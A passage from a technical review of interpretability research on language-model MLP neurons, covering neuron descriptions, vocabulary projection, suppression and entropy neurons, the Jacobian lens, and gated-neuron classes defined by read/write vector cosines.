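The Llama averages come from 100 neurons. The descriptions did not change between simulators, so the drop from 0.61 to 0.38 is due to the simulator alone. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that mean nothing to a human reader. In their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) argue more broadly that a high score may reflect the simulator's pattern matching more than the quality of the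 description. The difference from GPT-2 XL does not show that Llama's neurons are cleaner, because the model, the texts and the way of choosing descriptions all changed.

The choice of scoring text matters as much. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 1,000 tokens of ordinary text contain "stop" 20 times, including five times after "don't" and five times after "won't". Suppose also that 20 top-activating excerpts of 50 tokens each contain "stop" once, always after one of those two words. If the simulator follows each description exactly, the correlations are as follows.

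| Description | Ordinary text | Top excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad description fits the top excerpts as well as the correct one does. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, so the error would show up only if the random excerpts happened to contain "stop". They acknowledge that their scores do not represent a neuron's full range. Some of the neurons that mattered most for a given output had activations outside the top range, and some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

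In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

### How much one neuron reveals about a concept

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for neurons that track it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a text has some property, such as being in French. A sparse probe is restricted to a few neurons, and restricting it to one shows how well the best single neuron predicts the property. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties on seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.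 They found middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to one property of the context, while early layers represented many properties through combinations of neurons.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, used a cruder method that needs no training. They fed vocabulary tokens one at a time to four recent models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each MLP neuron's activation was positive or negative. They had token lists for 175 concepts, such as animals, metals and emotions. To score a neuron for a concept, they averaged the share of the concept's tokens that gave the expected sign and the share of other tokens that gave the opposite sign. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

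The best single neuron for a concept scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on average, depending on the model. Such a neuron is informative but would make a poor detector. For example, if a neuron with a score of 0.82 were right on 82% of the 50 tokens in a concept and 82% of the 20,000 tokens outside it, it would have the sign expected for the concept on 41 of the concept's tokens and on 3,600 others. Only about one in 90 of the tokens it picked out would belong to the concept. Picking the best of roughly 9,000 to 26,000 neurons also inflates the score. Even with entries of the residual stream, which are fewer than the neurons, random lists of tokens reached about 0.65 through selection alone.

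Many neurons together did far better. When Nalagatla and colleagues counted how many of a concept's neurons had the expected sign, a token from the concept outranked a random other token 97–99% of the time. This fits the view that each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. It is weaker evidence about what the neurons do, because the count leaves out how large each activation is. If the gate term of a SwiGLU neuron is −10 before the Swish function, the function returns about −0.0005. The activation still has a readable sign, but the neuron adds almost nothing to the stream. The tokens also appeared without context, so the test could not detect neurons that depend on earlier words, like the Michael Jordan neuron.

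Nalagatla and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the residual stream, conclude that its individual entries can be read one at a time. This seems to contradict the argument that a single entry means nothing by itself, but much of the result would follow from geometry. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees have the same sign along a random direction with probability 1 − θ/180, so vectors 60 degrees apart agree on two thirds of random directions and perpendicular vectors agree on half. Counting sign agreements over thousands of directions therefore works in almost any basis as a measure of how similar two vectors are. Good detection from many signs doesn't require the model's own coordinates to be special.

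Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and reports that they compute concepts "off-axis". Here, the axis is the direction in which the unembedding reads the answer, not an individual neuron or entry of the stream, so the result does not contradict the previous finding, as the title might suggest. For each layer, Oskin converted what the layer wrote into token scores and measured the angle between those scores and the model's final ones. For MLP layers, the angle stayed near 85 degrees through the first half of the network and fell to about 55 degrees at the end.

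The two findings are compatible. For example, the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1), yet each of its entries has a readable sign. The papers also agree that the model's answer becomes readable only about three quarters of the way through the network or later. Nalagatla and colleagues also found that the entries that best detect a concept are almost unrelated to those through which the unembedding reads the concept's tokens, as expected if concepts sit off the read-out axis.

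They differ on whether the coordinates themselves matter. Oskin compared two models that differed only in their random starting point. After he aligned their read-out directions, the directions they used for intermediate concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than random ones. He also chose random axes in advance and trained models to organise their intermediate layers along them, with little loss in quality. This supports the view that training need not give an entry of the stream any particular meaning. Neither experiment settles the question for MLP neurons, because Oskin measured what whole layers write.

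### From firing to function

All of this evidence is correlational, and it cannot show what a neuron writes because a neuron's write vector does not affect its activation. If someone replaced every write vector in a layer with random numbers, the lists of top texts for that layer would stay the same. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or counting sentences.

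Bills and colleagues also devised a score that takes the output into account. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations preserve the predictions perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average. Because this score took a lot of computation, they relied mostly on the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons with the most confident descriptions had a causal role in how the model handled the concepts named, and found little or none.

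## What a neuron writes: evidence from projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Collecting the texts that activate a neuron tests only half of the detect-and-write interpretation. The other half concerns the write vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers can examine without running the model. They usually do this by vocabulary projection, which multiplies the write vector by the unembedding and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This list is much easier to read than several thousand raw weights, but it shows only one of the ways a neuron can influence the output.

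### The direct effect on a logit

Let u_t be the row of the unembedding for token t. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit of t is the dot product of u_t and the final stream vector. That vector is a sum of everything the model has written at the position, so neuron i's own share of the logit is

a_i(x) (u_t · w_out,i)

Geva and colleagues (2022) separate this product into a static score, u_t · w_out,i, and a dynamic coefficient, the activation a_i. The static scores rank the vocabulary in a fixed order, and the activation determines how strongly that ranking applies to a given input. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the neuron multiplies the probability of token t by exp(a_i (u_t · w_out,i)) before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

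For example, suppose a write vector has a score of 2 for "basketball", 0 for "the" and −1 for "piano".

| Token | Static score | Factor at activation 1.5 | Factor at activation −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 2 | 20 | 0.05 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| piano | −1 | 0.22 | 4.5 |

The last column can't apply to a ReLU neuron, but for a gated neuron the bottom of the list matters as much as the top. It can matter for GPT-2's GELU neurons too, since Geva and colleagues sometimes found negative activations among the ten largest contributions in a layer. Only differences between tokens affect the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged.

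The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the unembedding. As with the normalisation before an MLP layer, the neighbouring weights can absorb everything in this step except the division by a single number. That number depends on the whole stream, including what the neuron has written, so the formula is accurate only if the neuron barely changes the number. Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's write vectors with and without normalising them first. The two sets of top 30 tokens had an average overlap of 64.5%, measured as intersection over union, which corresponds to about 23 or 24 shared tokens.

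The formula also leaves out what later layers do with the written vector, which is a larger omission. They can amplify it, cancel it, transform it or copy it to other positions, and the formula covers only the part that reaches the end of the model unchanged. For a neuron in the last MLP layer, that part is the whole effect apart from normalisation, but a neuron in the first layer has nearly the whole model after it, so the formula can miss much of its effect.

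### Write vectors and the next word

If a neuron detects a pattern and writes a prediction, its write vector should promote the words that tend to follow the pattern. Geva and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study of the 16-layer WikiText model. For every neuron, they compared the top-scoring token of the write vector with the word that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, to as much as 3.5%. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 268,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

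This baseline makes the result look stronger than it is, because some words are more common than others. About one word in 20 in English text is "the", so always guessing "the" might match about as often as the write vectors did. A fairer baseline would have paired each write vector with another neuron's top passage.

Individual neurons provide better evidence. Geva and colleagues picked the 100 write vectors that assigned the highest probability to a single token, and looked at the 50 passages that most strongly activated each neuron. All but three of the neurons were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one passage continued with the predicted token. One layer-15 neuron promotes "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top passages, as in "owing in large part". A layer-16 neuron that promotes "line" matched 84% of the time, for example after "one ship of the". Word frequency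 can't explain such matches, so a few upper-layer neurons fit the key-value picture very well. But the other 54 neurons had no matches in their top passages, even though they were chosen for their confident predictions.

The same study shows why a single neuron's top token is a poor guide to what the layer predicts. Geva and colleagues projected each layer's whole output for 4,000 held-out passages. In every layer, the output's top token differed from the top token of all 4,096 neurons in at least about 68% of cases. This can happen even when every neuron is easy to interpret. For example, if one active neuron promotes drinks and another promotes goods historically traded from China, their combined output could rank "tea" first even if neither neuron does.

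| Token | Drinks neuron | Chinese goods neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| silk | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| tea | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The layer's top token is "tea", which neither neuron ranks first. When at least one neuron did share the layer's top token, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the text so far had fewer than five tokens in 43%. The paper suggests that single neurons may store very common patterns, while most other predictions require combinations of neurons.

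### Concepts in lists of promoted tokens

In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues asked a looser question, whether the tokens that a write vector promotes have anything in common. They sampled ten neurons per layer from the WikiText model, which they call WikiLM, and from the smallest GPT-2. Graduate students in language processing read the 30 top-scoring tokens for each write vector and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens. For example, one GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The students also annotated ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and the outputs of whole layers.

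| Vector projected | WikiLM: top tokens that fit a concept | GPT-2: top tokens that fit a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Single write vector | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer output | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole-layer output, without stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

In GPT-2, whole-layer outputs appeared to do better than single write vectors, but about three quarters of their matches were stopwords (very common words such as "the") or punctuation. Without these matches, whole-layer outputs did worse than random vectors in both models. Excluding stopwords made almost no difference to the single write vectors. Adding up hundreds of contributions therefore seems to hide most of what makes the individual ones readable.

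The random vectors still scored about two fifths as high as real write vectors. In GPT-2, the difference was about six tokens out of 30. Every vector has a top token, whether or not the vector means anything. Among 50,257 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match to any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.15 by chance. Related tokens also tend to have similar rows in the unembedding, so a vector that happens to lie near one of them will lie fairly near the others, and its top tokens will seem to share a theme. A visible pattern in the top 30 tokens is therefore weak evidence that a neuron writes a concept.

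The type of pattern matters more. For WikiLM's random vectors, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns, only names, a category Geva and colleagues had added because names make up so much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic patterns such as food or measurement covered 24.9% of the tokens promoted by real write vectors and only 4% of those promoted by random ones. A list with a shared meaning is therefore much better evidence than a list of surnames. However, ten random vectors are a small sample, and they don't show whether neurons are easier to read than other directions the layer could use. Random mixtures of a few real write vectors would test that.

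Deciding what counts as a single concept is difficult. For one WikiLM neuron in layer 6, the annotator assigned 24 of the 30 tokens to a pattern called "positions/directions", including "front", "aft", "north", "before" and "Then". Three more, "Name", "surname" and "name", formed a second pattern. Another annotator might split the first group into space and time, or count only one concept for the whole neuron. On average, the annotators found 1.5 concepts per write vector in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2. Nearly two thirds of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the true rate of readable tokens is higher than the annotations show, because the annotators saw word fragments and rare words without context.

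### Promotion and suppression

A write vector can change the prediction by raising a token's score or by lowering its competitors' scores. The 2020 study suggested that MLP layers might often lower the leading candidate's score so that another token takes its place. Geva and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a 24-layer GPT-2. They took the ten largest contributions in a layer, measured by activation size times write vector length, and examined the scores these gave to a token gaining or losing the top position.

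| Event in GPT-2 | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer reaches the top and stays there | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| The leading token loses the top position | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The mean score in the second row is close to zero, which suggests that leading tokens mostly lose their place because others rise past them. If veto were the main mechanism, the mean should be clearly negative. The pattern was the same in WikiLM, with smaller numbers. But the ten largest contributions typically account for only about 5% of the combined size of all contributions in a layer, so many small negative scores could still add up. Geva and colleagues also saw strongly negative scores for the leading token in the last few layers. They later used projected token lists to choose ten neurons for an experiment on reducing toxic text.

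Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined the late layers more closely in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a study mainly of whether models that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same neurons. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens in five versions of GPT-2 medium and called a neuron universal if its best matches in the other versions correlated with it much more strongly than random mixtures of neurons did. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, passed, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to tokens starting with a particular letter, others to medical text or to a comma in the previous position. They also tended to activate rarely and have large weights.

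Gurnee and colleagues projected the write vectors of these neurons onto the vocabulary and found that, in the later layers, almost all of these neurons belonged to one of three classes.

| Class | Effect on the logits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | raises a small set of tokens, leaves the rest nearly unchanged | whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, mostly years |
| Suppression neuron | lowers a small set of tokens, leaves the rest nearly unchanged | tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
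| Partition neuron | raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the other | tokens that begin with a space against those that don't |

Researchers can detect these classes from the distribution of scores over the whole vocabulary, without reading the tokens. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, meaning that a few extreme scores stand out from the rest, as expected if a write vector has a single concept. The skew shows whether those extreme scores are positive or negative. In all five models, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues qualify the claim that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, because late layers also suppress them.

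The texts that activate a suppression neuron can be badly misleading about its effect. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is far more active when the next token is a year. Someone who saw only the passages that activate it most would probably expect it to promote years. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a well-calibrated estimate.

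### Neurons that matter without favouring any token

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its projected scores varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. Training penalised large weights, so these probably served a purpose. When Gurnee and colleagues raised the neuron's activation, the final normalisation divided the residual stream by a larger number. The model became less certain, but the ranking of tokens barely changed. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible tokens.

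The effect depends on the part of normalisation that the direct formula omits. Suppose the logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, so their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. A neuron then adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream, has the same length, and is mapped to zero by the unembedding. The stream becomes √2 times as long, so normalisation divides by a number √2 times as large, and the logits shrink to 2.8, 1.4 and 0. The probabilities change to 77%, 19% and 5%, although the neuron's score for every token is zero.

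In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) decomposed the unembedding of GPT-2 small into 768 perpendicular input directions, ranked by how strongly each one affects the logits. The strength falls to nearly zero at around direction 755, so about a dozen directions barely affect the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

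Stolfo and colleagues fixed one last-layer neuron at a time at its average activation and recorded how much the model's prediction error changed on 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation scale constant. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it greatly reduced the effects of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of their original size. They found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Preventing one of them from rising above its usual level on repeated text lowered the entropy of GPT-2 small's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, since it slightly increases the error on correct predictions and limits the error when the model is confidently wrong.

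Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Projection reveals such a neuron's effect on the logits, but that effect is easy to misinterpret. One neuron in Pythia 410M moves predictions closer to ordinary word frequencies even though it promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, because the model otherwise predicts common words even more often than they occur.

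Other neurons act through later attention layers. An attention head's weights over the earlier positions sum to one, and many heads put nearly all of that weight on the first token when their function doesn't apply to the input. In GPT-2 medium, the typical head writes a vector about 19 times shorter from the first token than from other positions, so attending to that token effectively switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found a layer-4 neuron whose write vector increases one layer-5 head's attention to the first token. The neuron suppresses that head's output, but a list of the neuron's top tokens would not show this.

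### Early layers and tied embeddings

Vocabulary projection assumes that a direction means the same thing in the layer that writes it as at the end of the model. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive and suggest that the lower layers may work in a different space, which would explain why their write vectors almost never predicted the next word. A different space would also fit Oskin's finding that what MLP layers write stays nearly perpendicular to the final answer through the first half of the network. Some early contributions also can't be naturally expressed in words, such as those that track a token's position in the text.

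Yet annotators in 2022 found concepts at every depth, covering at least 20% of top tokens in each GPT-2 layer and at least 40% in each WikiLM layer. A neuron's list of top tokens can evidently be coherent without describing its effect on the output. GPT-2's tied embeddings may be part of the reason. Each token's input vector is also its row in the unembedding, so the stream at the word "coffee" starts out as u_coffee plus a vector for the position. A first-layer neuron that writes something close to u_coffee may be strengthening the record of the current word for later layers to use. A last-layer neuron with the same write vector would have the same projection, but it would make "coffee" more likely as the next word.

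With untied embeddings, a token's input and output vectors can point in unrelated directions, so a researcher would need to project an early write vector onto the input embeddings to notice that it resembles a word the model has just read. Tied embeddings can make the token lists of early neurons easier to read without making them better predictions. They don't explain the classes of late neurons, though. When Gurnee and colleagues repeated their analysis on five Pythia models with untied embeddings (410 million to 6.9 billion parameters), they found largely the same shift from prediction to suppression.

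### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, a commonly used method, applies the unembedding to the whole stream at an intermediate layer. It rests on the same assumption as projecting a single write vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace this assumption with a measurement of how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ alters the final stream, at the same position and at later ones. They average the resulting matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, over positions and over 1,000 text samples to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer. The Jacobian lens multiplies the stream by J_ℓ before applying the unembedding. It is the same as the logit lens if J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

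The same correction works for a neuron. Its write vector's score for token t becomes u_t · (J_ℓ w_out,i), which includes the average response of the later layers. The correction is still approximate because it treats that response as linear and averages it over contexts. If a neuron promotes a token in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half, its score for that token can be zero.

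In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens begins to give useful readings at around 38% of the model's depth, compared with around 60% for the logit lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts on which the model must work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens did on all six types of prompt, although the margin was modest on two. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before about 58% of the model's depth it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

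In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens is as noisy as the logit lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether the method fails there or the stream doesn't yet contain anything a linear readout could turn into words. Their comparisons also cover the whole stream in large Claude models, so they don't show how much the correction would improve the token list of a single GPT-2 neuron. In a set of invited commentaries with Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

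Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also fed single directions into the next MLP layer and compared the size of its output with the output for random directions. In the middle of the model, the directions that the Jacobian lens associates with tokens produced outputs up to about ten times as large. The write vectors of single neurons produced outputs no larger than random directions did, at any depth. The test is artificial, because an MLP layer normally responds to everything in the stream at once. Still, the result suggests that a typical write vector is not one of the word-like directions that later layers respond to most strongly. Those directions also account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream, so lists of single tokens may not be able to describe most of what a model represents.

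### Combining activating texts with projected tokens

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions of a neuron improve when they draw on both its activating texts, which show when it fires, and its projected tokens, which show what it writes. They studied 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as well as features that sparse autoencoders had learned from several models. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

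Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model describe each unit from three sources of evidence: the texts that activated it most, the top and bottom 50 tokens of its vocabulary projection, and the tokens whose logits changed most when they set the unit to a high value. Unlike projection, the third source takes the later layers into account. They then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first set produced the higher average activation. For the output test, they amplified the unit while the model generated text, and a judge using the description had to pick that text from three sets, two of which came from amplifying other units, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

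Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by up to 15–30%. Combining all three sources generally beat any single one on both tests. For the Gemma-2 features, the gain over the best single source was 6–10%. The main exception was Choi and colleagues' method, which keeps the best-scoring of many candidate descriptions. It remained slightly ahead on the input test, which suits this kind of selection, but output-based descriptions still did better on the output test.

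The combination helps because a unit's trigger and its effect can be two parts of one function. One feature was active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the activation-based and projection-based descriptions of 100 features by hand and found them similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. In another 23%, the projection gave a more general version of the concept, and the remaining 13% showed no clear relation. These were learned features that had passed both tests, so the proportions could be quite different for ordinary neurons.

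The tests are lenient. A description that is far too broad can pass the input test, since the unit's average activation only has to be higher for one set of sentences than for the other. Longer descriptions may also have an advantage, because they give the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the unit. On the output test, success rates for units in MLP layers reached only 45–50%. If the judge guessed whenever a description was no help, the descriptions identified the right text in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. Weak steering may partly explain this, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the stream only gradually. They also didn't distinguish concepts a unit promotes from those it suppresses, so a description could name the right concept for a suppression neuron but get the direction of its effect wrong.

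## How a neuron's read and write vectors relate: measurements across whole models

Activating texts describe a neuron's input and projected tokens describe its output, but neither shows how the input and output relate. A neuron that detects a concept could write the same concept back, its opposite, or something new. Read and write vectors are in the same space, so researchers can compare them for every neuron in a model without first working out what either one means.

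### Measuring the match

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) computed it for every MLP neuron in 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. This took less than a minute per model. They treated two vectors as clearly related if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

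That threshold, a cosine of 0.5, is far above chance. It is about 32 times the typical magnitude for two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Random vectors would essentially never reach it, even across the model's 352,256 neurons.

A cosine of 0.5 between a neuron's read and write vectors is far from a perfect match. The vectors are 60 degrees apart, and only a quarter of the write vector's squared length lies along the read vector. Gerstner and Schütze found that the cosine in real neurons is almost never close to 1 or −1. They conclude that such neurons add new but related information, as a neuron would if it detected "Ireland" and wrote "Dublin".

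A neuron can read and write many concepts even when its read and write vectors have a high cosine. If both vectors are the same sum of 50 unrelated concept directions, their cosine is 1, yet the neuron writes all 50 concepts whenever one of them activates it.

### Six classes of gated neuron

A gated neuron has two read vectors to compare with its write vector. Gerstner and Schütze use the sign of the cosine between w_in and w_out but only the size of the cosine between w_gate and w_out, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the sign of the second cosine without changing what the neuron does. This gives six classes. In the examples below, "review" stands for the direction that predicts the word "review". The first five examples are Gerstner and Schütze's, and the last is the gated version of the Michael Jordan neuron.

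| Class | w_gate | w_in | w_out | Effect when the gate term is positive | Share of OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | review | review | review | adds more "review" | 0.07% |
| Depletion | review | review | minus review | removes some "review" | 0.24% |
| Conditional enrichment | verb expected | review | review | strengthens any leaning for or against "review" | 34.7% |
| Conditional depletion | verb expected | review | minus review | weakens any leaning for or against "review" | 3.5% |
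| Proportional change | review | verb expected | review | adds "review" if a verb is expected, subtracts it if a verb is unlikely | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Michael | Jordan | basketball | adds "basketball" if both names are present | 54.6% |

Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in the first five classes input manipulators because they write along a direction they read. The orthogonal output class matches the popular picture of a neuron that detects one concept and writes a different one. It is the largest class in OLMo-7B, but 45% of the model's neurons fall outside it.

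### Enrichment early, depletion late

In Llama-3.2-3B, input manipulators make up 25% of all neurons and up to 50% in layers 7–11. More than 80% of them are conditional enrichment neurons. The few input manipulators in the late layers are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Across all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. The first layer varies widely between models. Some models, including OLMo, also have a sizeable group of conditional depletion neurons in the middle layers.

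The 0.5 threshold divides a continuous distribution of neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons whose cosine between w_in and w_out is around zero, which we would expect if orthogonal output neurons were unrelated to their inputs. In most layers, the main group has a clearly positive cosine, and many neurons in it fall below 0.5. In the last few layers, the whole group shifts below zero.

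Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that the early neurons carry out the first step of factual recall, in which a model adds related information to its representation of a subject. Several neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fit this idea. One activates on "Italy", and when they projected its weights onto the input embeddings, "Italy" appeared for all three vectors and "Rome" for the two read vectors. However, they noticed these neurons partly because the neurons responded to a named entity, and they examined most of them only briefly. They suggest that the late depletion neurons remove information the model no longer needs to predict the next token.

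These classes cover far more neurons than the vocabulary-based classes of Gurnee and colleagues. When Gerstner and Schütze adapted the vocabulary-based classes to OLMo-7B, only 2,735 neurons (0.8%) belonged to any of them. The model's only two entropy neurons are both conditional depletion neurons.

### How the gate reverses a neuron's effect

The names of the classes describe what a neuron does when its gate term is positive. Let r be the dot product of w_in with the stream and g the gate term. The neuron adds Swish(g) × r × w_out, so, leaving normalisation aside, the dot product along w_in changes from r to

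r × (1 + Swish(g) × (w_in · w_out))

If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6 or −0.6, the neuron multiplies r by the following factors.

| Gate term g | Swish(g) | Factor at cosine 0.6 | Factor at cosine −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| −5 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

A slightly negative gate term swaps enrichment and depletion. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the reversed effect is usually weaker, but it can still matter if r is large. Researchers have often treated smooth functions such as Swish and GELU as versions of ReLU. Under that simplification, the lower two rows would equal 1.

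*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) provides independent evidence that small negative values matter. Removing only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons made models worse at predicting tokens that mainly serve sentence structure.

### Two read vectors for one concept

In most neurons, the two read vectors are nearly perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze show that they can still both detect the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, if w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1), and the concept's direction is (1, 1), the two read vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept.

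Double checking can make detection more precise. The table compares this neuron with one whose read vectors are both (1, 0).

| Input | Activation, both read vectors (1, 0) | Activation, read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 0) | 3.5 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron with identical read vectors activates strongly on half of the plane, wherever the first number is well above zero. The double-checking neuron has strong positive activations only in the quarter where both numbers are positive. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this precision may explain why conditional classes are so much larger than unconditional ones. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that when an input passes the gate but points the other way along w_in, the neuron subtracts its write vector at full strength instead of writing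 nothing.

Double checking also makes read vectors harder to label. Two perpendicular vectors can't both have a cosine above 0.71 with the same concept, so each must contain a large component unrelated to it. Someone who inspected only one vector could easily pick the wrong label.

### A clear neuron and an awkward one

Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B, using the cosines, the tokens its vectors project to, and texts that activate it. The enrichment neuron, number 4737 in layer 28, is easy to interpret. All three of its vectors project to "review" and similar tokens. The cosine is 0.71 between w_in and w_out, 0.50 between w_gate and w_out, and 0.53 between w_in and w_gate. The neuron's largest activation, 13.75, occurred at the line break after an e-book's description, just before the word "Reviews". The neuron detects that "review" is a likely continuation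 and makes it more likely.

Even this neuron barely qualifies for its class. A conditional enrichment neuron in the same layer plays a similar role for "well", for example after "Oh", but its cosine between w_gate and w_out is 0.41. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the line between conditional and unconditional neurons is somewhat arbitrary.

Neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer, is a depletion neuron for "again". Its w_in points towards "again", while w_gate and w_out point away from it. The cosine between w_in and w_out is −0.85. The cosine between w_in and w_gate is −0.72, so the gate and linear terms should usually have opposite signs and the activation should usually be negative, but it is often positive.

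Gerstner and Schütze (2026) made the neuron easier to understand by sorting its activations by the signs of both terms. Their follow-up paper, *GLUScope*, presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts and collected the strongest examples for each combination of signs. The tool reverses the signs of w_in and w_out, but the table keeps the signs used in the 2025 study.

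| Gate term | Linear term | What the neuron adds | Actual next token in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | minus "again" | usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| positive | negative | "again" | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | "again" | often "again", for instance after "once" |
| negative | negative | minus "again" | no clear pattern |

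In the first row, the neuron may keep the model from confusing "again" with similar adverbs. For the second, Gerstner and Schütze suggest that unrelated concepts sometimes happen to push the stream towards "minus again", and that the neuron corrects this interference. The third row is the easiest to interpret. "Again" is already a plausible prediction and the neuron strengthens it, which contradicts the neuron's label. The activations in this row are small, so a search for the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed them.

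### The opposite pattern in older models

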